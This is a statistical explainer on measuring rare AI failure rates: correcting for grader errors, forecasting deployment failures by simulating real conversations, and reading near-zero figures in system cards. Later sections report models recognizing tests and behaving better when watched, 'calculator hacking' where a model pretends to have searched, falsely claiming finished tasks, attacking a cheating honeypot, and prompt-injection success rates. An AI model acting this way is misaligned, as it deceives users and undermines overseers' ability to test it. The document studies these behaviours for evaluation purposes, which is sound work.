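All these forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluator's. Someone who revises a prompt that didn't work is no longer drawing at random from that distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who do not adapt, and left changes in the distribution to later work.

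Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of prompts can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases. In the password game, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types.

A developer can allow for a limited difference between the test prompts and those from real users. If, at every high level of risk, prompts above that level are at most ten times as common in real use as in the test, forecasting for ten times as many prompts covers the difference. In the earlier example, this would raise the forecast for a million prompts from 6.5% to 16%, before allowing for errors in the line. Any such limit is hard to justify for a determined attacker, who may send almost nothing but dangerous prompts.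 Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, when the prompts come from real users and less extrapolation is needed.

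## Errors made by the grader that counts failures

A grader labeled twelve of System A's 20,000 outputs as failures, and every estimate so far has assumed that all 20,000 labels are correct. But some of the twelve may be benign, and some of the other 19,988 may be failures.

### How false alarms outnumber real failures

Two rates describe a grader that gives yes-or-no labels. Sensitivity, *r*, is another name for recall, the probability that the grader flags a failure. Specificity is the probability that it passes an output that is benign. The false-positive rate, *f*, is one minus the specificity. The positive predictive value (PPV) is another name for precision, the share of flags that are right, and it also depends on the failure rate *p*:

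PPV = *rp*/[*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.0001, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.0005. In a million outputs, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 500 benign outputs. The recorded rate is therefore 0.00059, about six times the true rate. The grader labels 99.95% of outputs correctly, but only about 15% of the outputs it flags are failures.

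Missed failures distort the recorded rate much less than false alarms do. A sensitivity of 90% makes the rate 10% too low, however rare failures are, whereas false alarms raise it by a factor that grows without limit as failures become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content violating its policies. If 0.1% of views go to such content and the model's false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the recorded violations are false.

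If a fraction *p* of outputs are failures, half of a grader's flags will be right when it is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to flag a failure as a benign output. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, gives this ratio as 99 for an event rate of 1%. For a failure rate of 0.06%, the ratio is about 1,670.

Published graders often have false-positive rates so high that most of their flags would be wrong if failures were rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that verify citations, and calculates that if 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. For *SARSteer* (2025), people relabeled 500 outputs that a model had judged for safety. The model had flagged 43 of the 314 outputs that people considered safe (a false-positive rate of 13.7%) and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. With those error rates and a true failure rate of 0.0006,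 about one flag in 230 would be right. Ordinary outputs are probably easier to judge than those 500, but the false-positive rate would have to be more than 200 times lower for half of the flags to be right.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards from the recorded rate *q*. Every flag is either a caught failure or a false alarm, so

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

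Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

A's recorded rate is 0.0006. If the grader has a false-positive rate of 0.0005 and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.0001/0.8995, or about 0.00011, and only about two of A's twelve flags are real failures.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula can't be used if *r* equals *f*, because a flag then carries no information. A more common problem with rare failures is a negative estimate. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists this as one of the method's two main weaknesses. With the same error rates, B's recorded rate of 0.0002 gives a corrected rate of −0.0003.

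*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a language model that decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the recorded rate was below the estimated false-positive rate of 3.2%. A corrected rate of zero therefore means only that the model labeled no more pairs similar than would be expected from false positives alone. The 3.2% estimate came from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 9%.

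The second weakness that Izbicki and colleagues discuss is that evaluators often treat the error rates as known. When they come from validation data, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(*q̂*) + *p*² Var(*r̂*) + (1 − *p*)² Var(*f̂*)]/(*r* − *f*)².

If *p* is tiny, the false-positive-rate term dominates because the sensitivity term is close to zero, so Pinterest's team sizes its validation budget by the number of benign items.

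Suppose an evaluator runs A's grader on 1,000 outputs known to be benign, and the grader flags none of them. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.003, five times A's recorded rate, so all twelve of A's flags could be false. This validation adds nothing to the original test, in which twelve flags in 20,000 outputs already limit the false-positive rate to about 0.001, because the twelve include any false alarms. To show that false alarms account for at most a tenth of A's recorded rate, the evaluator would need about 50,000 benign outputs without a false alarm. The Pinterest team also uses a tenth as its rule of thumb for when to start applying the correction.

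An interval can also be too narrow when the grader makes no false positives in validation. The study of AI reviewers computed its intervals by repeatedly redrawing the grader's errors at the observed rates. If the observed false-positive rate were zero, every redraw would also give zero, and the interval would treat the true rate as known to be zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding one correct and one incorrect label to each validation count. For A, with a grader that made no false positives on 1,000 benign outputs and caught 90 of 100 known failures, the paper's method gives a 95% interval from zero to about 0.0019.

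An evaluator who needs only an upper limit on the failure rate can skip the correction for false alarms, because treating every flag as real can make the estimate too high but never too low. The evaluator still needs to know the grader's sensitivity, and measuring it requires real failures, which are scarce. If the grader caught nine of ten known failures, its sensitivity could still be as low as 61%. Using 61% instead of 90% would raise A's upper limit by nearly half.

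### Checking the flags and a sample of the rest

Two-phase labeling avoids estimating the grader's error rates separately. In the first phase, the grader labels every output. In the second, people check all the flagged outputs and a random sample of the others. The estimated failure rate is

[confirmed flags + missed failures found × (unflagged outputs/unflagged outputs checked)]/*N*,

where *N* is the total number of outputs.

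Suppose reviewers confirm all twelve of A's flags, then check 2,000 of the 19,988 unflagged outputs and find no failures. The estimate stays at 0.0006. But by the rule of three, the missed rate could still be as high as 0.0015, two and a half times the recorded rate, or nearly 30 missed failures in the test. If the reviewers had found one missed failure, it would have counted as ten, and the estimate would have risen to 0.0011.

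*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) used a variant of this design, in which people check only a random sample of the flags. It tested a language model that flagged posts where AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Reviewers checked 600 flagged posts and found that 12.0% of the high-confidence flags and 41.1% of the medium-confidence ones were wrong. They also found 6 missed disclosures in 361 unflagged posts (1.7%). The paper calls the first two percentages false-positive rates, but they are shares of flagged posts, and a false-positive rate is the share of benign posts that were flagged. It also calls the 1.7% a false-negative rate, which would be the share of real disclosures that the model missed, but it is a share of unflagged posts.

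The distinction affects the paper's conclusion that the model rarely missed disclosures. If the model had flagged 5% of all posts, these figures would imply a sensitivity of about 71%. If it had flagged 1%, the sensitivity would be 32%, because there would be many more unflagged posts, to which the 1.7% applies, for each flagged post.

### Using the grader's score to choose what to check

Many graders give a score as well as a label, and missed failures tend to score just below the threshold for a flag. An evaluator can divide the unflagged outputs by score into groups, called strata, and check a larger share of the outputs in the higher-scoring strata. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that scores that predict failures poorly make this less efficient but can't bias the estimate, as with the learner-guided tests described earlier.

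Suppose A's grader missed eight failures, seven of them among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged outputs. A simple random sample of 2,000 unflagged outputs would estimate the number of missed failures with a standard error of about 8.5. If reviewers instead checked all 1,000 high-scoring outputs and a random 1,000 of the other 18,988, the standard error would be about 4.2. However, this design gives a weaker guarantee about the low-scoring outputs. If reviewers found no failures in their sample of those, up to about 55 could remain there, compared with 28 among all the unflagged outputs if a simple random sample of 2,000 had found none.

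Pinterest gets a similar gain by sampling items with probability proportional to their views times a risk score from separate safety models, then reweighting the results. This made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples for three policy areas. In a simulation where about 0.5% of items were violations, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power increased the share of violations in the sample to about 20%, but a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate, and the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score.

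### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few human labels with many cheap ones from a grader. People label a random sample of *m* outputs, which the grader also labels. The estimate is the grader's failure rate on the other *n* outputs, plus the average difference between the human and grader labels in the sample. In the more general form that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) presents, a factor λ controls how much the estimate relies on the grader:

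p̂ = (average human label) + λ × (grader's rate on the *n* outputs − grader's rate on the *m* outputs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives an estimate that doesn't use the grader. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, because the grader's errors affect both of its rates equally on average. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods and proves that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. The table below applies the formulas to a test of 20,000 independent outputs, with the error rates given earlier and a true failure rate of 10 per 100,000. In every row with human labels, people label about 2,000 outputs.

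| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's labels alone | 59 | 17 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with sensitivity known | 10 | 59 |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 10 | 54 |
| Human labels alone | 10 | 22 |
| PPI++ with the best possible λ | 10 | 21 |
| Two-phase labeling | 10 | 10 |

With this grader, Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI are much worse than ignoring the grader. Both methods have to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.0005 from 2,000 labels, and the error in that estimate is larger than the failure rate. Two-phase labeling does best because reviewers look at every flag, so false alarms add no uncertainty. If the grader never raised false alarms, PPI would match two-phase labeling, with a standard error of 10.

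The row for PPI++ is optimistic because an evaluator has to estimate the best λ from the human labels. A random sample of 2,000 outputs would contain no failures 82% of the time. The estimates of λ, the failure rate and its standard error would then all be zero.

More general results support this. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the grader's labels correlate strongly enough with the human labels, and that the required correlation depends on the number of human labels. *Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) also finds that PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone when those labels are scarce. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses machine learning to choose which cases to label, reports that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have on a rare-event data set.

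### Tests of bias correction on language-model graders

Most tests of these corrections use outcomes that are far from rare. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 validation outputs, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. Intervals based on the raw labels almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

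They then used GPT-4.1-mini to judge pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better answer. When they used a tenth of the pairs as validation data, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven judges they examined on this benchmark was accurate enough to improve on a direct estimate from the same human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

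That condition is much harder to meet when failures are rare. For a grader with 90% sensitivity, Lee and colleagues' formula requires a false-positive rate below about 72% of the true failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.0001, that means fewer than one false positive per 14,000 benign outputs.

Rogan-Gladen has the advantage of remaining valid when evaluators add extra failures to the validation set, as they often do, provided the grader's error rates are the same there as in the test. PPI needs the same failure rate in both sets, or weights that adjust for the difference. If half of the validation outputs were failures, unweighted PPI would estimate A's rate at about 0.05, about 500 times a true rate of 0.0001.

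*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit α. The method converts α into the rate at which the grader would flag outputs, *f* + (*r* − *f*)α, and subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in both the test and the grader's error rates. The system passes if its recorded rate is below the result. In the paper's illustration, with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, every practical method had much less power than a test given the grader's exact error rates. For a system like A, the 100 human labels would contain no failures 94% of the time, so the sensitivity would be undefined.

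In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together by maximum likelihood, but keep each error rate within a 75% Bayesian interval from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with unstratified alternatives. Stratifying outputs by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when there were few human labels.

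The constraint could cause harm when failures are rare. After 1,000 benign outputs without a false alarm, an equal-tailed interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 0.00013 to 0.0021. The method would then assume at least two or three false alarms in A's test, even if the grader never made one.

### Errors that differ between two systems

If a grader has the same error rates on two systems, it shrinks the difference between them but keeps the direction:

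*q*_A − *q*_B = (*r* − *f*)(*p*_A − *p*_B).

If the grader's error rates differ between two systems, it may record different failure rates even when the systems fail equally often. Suppose A and B both fail at a rate of 0.0001, and the grader catches 90% of failures from each. If its false-positive rate is 0.0005 on A's outputs and 0.0001 on B's, the recorded failure rates will be about 0.0006 and 0.0002, as in the invented data. Detecting such a small difference in false-positive rates takes about as many outputs as comparing the failure rates did. It is easier to have people check all 16 flagged outputs without knowing which system produced each one, but this does not show whether the grader missed more failures from one system.

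Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a case in which a judge's errors reversed a comparison. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying Rogan-Gladen with the same error rates for both models increased this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ with separate labels correctly gave Gemma a lead, but of 14.9 points, about three times the actual one.

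Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, for each system. The correction divides by *J*, so a small *J* magnifies every error. Here the values were a clear warning, at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. On math questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, but correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma significantly behind when the two were practically tied. Finding no significant difference in *J* therefore doesn't justify using the same error rates for both systems. *J* is also a poor guide when failures are rare. In the earlier example, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.0005 had a *J* of almost 0.9, but 85% of its flags were wrong.

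A grader's errors can differ between systems for several reasons. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs could raise a safety judge's rate of missed failures by up to 24 percentage points. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that an attack may seem more successful only because it triggers more false alarms from the judge.

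Such differences also weaken an argument in *SARSteer*, which proposes a defense for audio-language models. It concludes that the judge's many false alarms make the defense look less effective than it is. That follows if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defense. But the judge often flagged safe responses because of their topic, and a defense that changes how a model refuses could also change how often the judge makes this error.

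### Human error and disputed failures

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people also make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this on a medical labeling platform where 20% of the unlabeled cases were positive. They varied the share of positives among the cases workers got feedback on, and recommend raising that share to reduce misses. They also recommend asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels and then recalibrating them. The task is much harder for a reviewer checking 2,000 of A's unflagged outputs, who might see no failures at all. If reviewers caught only 80% of the failures they saw, the bound on A's missed rate would rise from 0.0015 to about 0.0019.

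At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers had a lower false-positive rate than a single reviewer, as judged by policy experts. The difference was 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 points in another. A single reviewer must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the benign items in the first area, about 30 times A's recorded rate. Those test items may have been harder than ordinary content, but a second opinion on every flag is probably worth the cost.

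Some disagreements are about the definition of a failure rather than the output. Dobi and colleagues report that their grader's false positives are usually borderline cases and rarely harmless content. They count these as errors because the metric has to follow the written policy. When a widely viewed item keeps appearing as a violation, experts decide whether the cause is an ambiguous policy, a new kind of threat or a mistake by the grader. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Without either, sensitivity and specificity have no fixed meaning, because both depend on which outputs count as failures.

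An evaluator can report the rate under both a strict and a broad definition of failure. If reviewers agreed that five of A's twelve flagged outputs were failures and four were benign, but disagreed about the other three, the rate would be 0.00025 (exact 95% interval 0.00008 to 0.00058) without counting the disputed outputs as failures and 0.0004 (0.00017 to 0.00079) with them. These intervals treat outputs as independent. A larger test would narrow both intervals, but the evaluator would still need a clearer definition to close the gap between the two rates.

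## Whether a test rate holds in deployment, and how it is reported

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which prompts and outputs a test happened to contain, but not for differences between the test and real use. With 100 times as many prompts, System A's interval would be a tenth as wide, but it would still be an interval for A's failure rate under test conditions. If people use A differently, its failure rate in deployment could lie far outside that interval.

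Test prompts often differ from the prompts in real use. OpenAI's system cards, which report safety tests of new models, include results on difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared these results with failure rates in later use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such answers in real ChatGPT use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns.

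A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. An agent's tools may respond differently in a test, for instance if a fixed copy replaces a live website. Users adapt by bringing new kinds of work to a more capable model, and some look for wordings that get past its refusals.

### Reweighting by prompt type

An evaluator who knows the mix of prompts in real use can correct for a different mix in the test. The evaluator sorts the prompts into types, or strata, estimates the failure rate *p*ₛ in each, and averages these rates using each stratum's share of real use, *W*ₛ:

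failure rate in use = Σ *W*ₛ*p*ₛ.

In the earlier example, A's failure rate was 0.0025 on requests for medical advice and 0.000125 on other prompts. If a hospital website adopts A and 40% of its prompts are medical, instead of the 20% in the test, the estimate becomes

0.4 × 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.000125 = 0.001075,

which is about 80% higher than the test rate of 0.0006. On a site where only 5% of prompts are medical, it would be 0.00024. The hospital estimate is also less certain. It depends mostly on 100 medical prompts, only four of which produced failures, so its standard error is about 0.0006 after allowing for clustering, compared with 0.00031 for the original rate.

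Reweighting cannot help with a stratum that the test left out. Suppose 1% of prompts in real use come with an attached file, and the test had none. The failure rate on those prompts could be anything from 0 to 1, so A's overall rate could be from about 0.0006 to 0.0106. A failure rate of 6% on those prompts would double the overall rate. Until the evaluator has tested some prompts with attached files, the best option is to report the rate for the other prompts and state what share of use they make up.

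The method also assumes that prompts of the same type fail equally often in the test and in use. If the test's medical prompts were short questions but patients paste in long case histories, the estimate could be wrong even with the right weights. Finer strata reduce this problem but leave fewer failures in each. A's twelve failures are hardly enough for more than two strata.

### Forecasts from real conversations

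Deployment simulation, the method Williams and colleagues tested, needs no strata because it draws its prompts at random from recent use. To forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates in the 20 categories, the team had it write the next reply in conversations between users and GPT-5.2. The same grader counted failures in these replies and, after the release, in real GPT-5.4 conversations. A constant error in the grader would affect both counts, so close agreement between them does not show that either gives the true failure rate.

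The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of its 20 categories cover disallowed content and unsafe handling of vulnerable users. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, though one records whether the model's reasoning mentions being in an evaluation.

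The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

Each forecast is a Jeffreys estimate, (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) for *K* failures in *N* simulated replies, so no forecast is exactly zero. The team scored each forecast by its average negative log-likelihood on the real data, which is the log loss described earlier, so a lower score is better. For small rates, a forecast of *p* scores worse than a perfect forecast of the actual rate *q* by about

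*q* ln(*q*/*p*) − *q* + *p*.

For a given ratio of *q* to *p*, this penalty is proportional to *q*, so common failures dominate the average. The penalty for forecasting fabricated facts 2.5 times too low was about 40 times the penalty for forecasting extremist content 3.5 times too low.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One reuses the previous model's rate in real use. The other converts a model's results on the difficult prompts into a rate, using a line fitted to three earlier models in each category.

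### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. Among the rates for which the difficult prompts offered a comparison, 13 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of these (92%), while the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54%).

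The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of failure are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

Zero counts also explain part of the gap in predicting direction. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer to them, so the difficult prompts predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation predicts the direction correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

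The formal tests checked whether the simulation's average score was better than each simpler forecast's. They used a one-sided version of the sign-flip test described earlier, with categories in place of prompts.

| GPT-5.4 forecasts | p-value against the previous model's rates | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
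| After corrections, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.66 does not support the claim that simulation beats the previous model's rates. It is also weak evidence that simulation is no better, because a few common categories largely determine the result. Without the fabricated-facts category, the average would have favored simulation. The comparison with difficult prompts looks more favorable to simulation, but its p-value of 0.006 came from a version of the difficult-prompt forecast with a programming error. Fixing the error made that forecast a stronger baseline and raised the p-value to 0.047. The team made the fix after seeing the outcomes, so it does not treat the new p-value as confirmatory.

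OpenAI emphasizes that the simulation predicted better than the previous model's rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It did so in only 3 of the 9 categories that changed less. A developer cannot know before release which categories will change that much, so the overall result of 11 out of 20 is a better guide.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it was based on about three failures, and the exact 95% interval would run from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. The actual rate was eight times that upper limit.

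Calculator hacking was one of five categories in which the GPT-5.4 forecast was wrong by more than a factor of two. All five forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety decision.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' prompts changed or because the simulation did not reproduce real conditions. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two factors:

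forecast/actual = (rate on GPT-5.2 prompts/rate on GPT-5.4 prompts) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prompts/actual rate).

All the rates on the right are GPT-5.4's, and the two labeled by their prompts come from simulation. The first factor measures the change in prompts, and the second measures how well the simulation reproduces real conditions. The factors can cancel out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are close to one.

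Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was 21-fold, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this.

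Rates also vary while a model is in use. In a typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers sampled GPT-5.2's prompts from a long period and now think using only the most recent prompts might have worked better.

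Tool use is harder to reproduce than chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues ran a separate test on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using another model to imitate the tools. That model was given the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

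OpenAI then showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of each task. The judge picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the imitator lacked these aids. A result of 50% would mean this judge could not tell them apart, but the imitator was also GPT-5.4, and another model might notice differences that both missed. Comparing failure rates is a more relevant check. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, its failure rates were roughly within the error bars of the real ones.

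### Failures too rare for the simulation

OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure occurring once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations.

Discovering an unknown kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 real conversations. They planned for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any, so they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each one. A kind with an expected count of 20 has a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times, so the smallest rate the audit could reliably detect was 20/700,000, or about 1 in 35,000.

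The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's conversations. Even if the assumptions hold, a service that gives a million answers a day could have up to 28 failures a day of an unidentified kind. The assumption that the audit notices everything that happens ten times has little support so far. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that failure was relatively common.

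The researchers suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and reweight the results. This would make it possible to detect rarer failures among those that existing prompts can trigger, but it would not reveal failures that arise only when a new model has abilities or tools that nobody could use before.

### Models that recognize tests

Recognition can make a test look much safer than real use. If a model recognizes a share *s* of the test prompts, and its failure rate is *p*_R on those and *p*_U on the rest, the test measures

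*s* × *p*_R + (1 − *s*) × *p*_U.

Suppose a model's failure rate in deployment is 0.0006, but it recognizes 99% of test prompts and never fails on those it recognizes. If it fails at its usual rate on the rest, its test rate is 0.000006, and a test of 20,000 outputs will contain no failures about 89% of the time. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.00015, a quarter of the real failure rate. System C, which had no failures in testing, could be such a model.

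Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labeled 99% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. These figures do not measure how often the model notices a test without being asked, or how often it changes its behavior as a result.

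A second measure was how often the model stated in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. It did so in 26.8% of conversations from tests for scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend), but in only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. This measure undercounts recognition if a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Simulated conversations are clearly less recognizable than conventional tests on both measures, which is a strong reason to use them even though forecasts based on them are imperfect.

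Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two Astra models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but if the newer one recognizes more of those tests, it could still fail more often in use.

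### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. These conversations took place with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, so they are a dated sample of chatbot use. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent OpenAI traffic. Simulations using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than chance.

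Outsiders usually can't read a model's reasoning either, and some failures are hard to identify without it. For example, a statement counts as a fabricated fact when the model's own reasoning indicates that it is untrue. When the grader could not see the reasoning, the average error on the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

Anyone can use a public data set like WildChat to run the same prompts on models from different companies. But WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and the check against real use covered only OpenAI's models, so the results may be a worse guide to other companies' models than to OpenAI's.

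### Near-zero rates in system cards

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* in September 2026 and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November. Several rates in the September card are at or near zero.

One table covers computer tasks in realistic workplaces, with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Astra's rate of "service disruption" is 0.0% without a policy that tells it when to ask for approval, and 0.3% with that policy, which users get by default. The table doesn't give the number of runs, and its rates are rounded to one decimal place. The 0.0% could therefore mean no failures in 100 runs, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3%, or four in 10,000, with an upper bound of 0.09%.

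The difference between the two entries is too small to show that the approval policy makes disruption more likely. In a test of about 290 to 400 runs, one failure rounds to 0.3%, so the entries may differ by a single failure. There is better evidence of a difference between models. With the policy, the overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with only 350 independent runs per model, a gap that large would have a p-value of about 0.005. None of these percentages estimates a rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures.

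Another test gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, where attacking it would be cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this "honeypot" in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The improvement on this test is far too large to be due to chance, but Astra's true attack rate is less certain. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, which implies at least 75 runs. If there were exactly 75 and they were independent, the upper bound on its attack rate would be 4%. If they were repeated attempts at a few problems, the bound for new problems would be higher. OpenAI warns that this result does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

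The card also reports 99.99% robustness on tests in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. Because that figure is rounded, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, or 50 to 150 failures in a million such attacks.

The card gives two very different figures for malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, measured per query. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time when they had 15 attempts at each scenario. The number of attempts explains only part of the difference, because 15 independent attempts with a 0.21% chance each would succeed at least once only 3.1% of the time. The two sets of tests also used different attacks.

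Comparisons between models also need counts. The card's overview reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated Codex tasks. If the counts were 10 and 20, the conditional test for two counts would give a p-value of about 0.10, but if they were 100 and 200, chance would not plausibly explain the difference.

A model with a measured failure rate of zero on difficult prompts can still fail regularly in use. On difficult prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4. In real use, it fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns. The difficult prompts came from earlier models' failures, so a new model can stop failing on them while still failing elsewhere.

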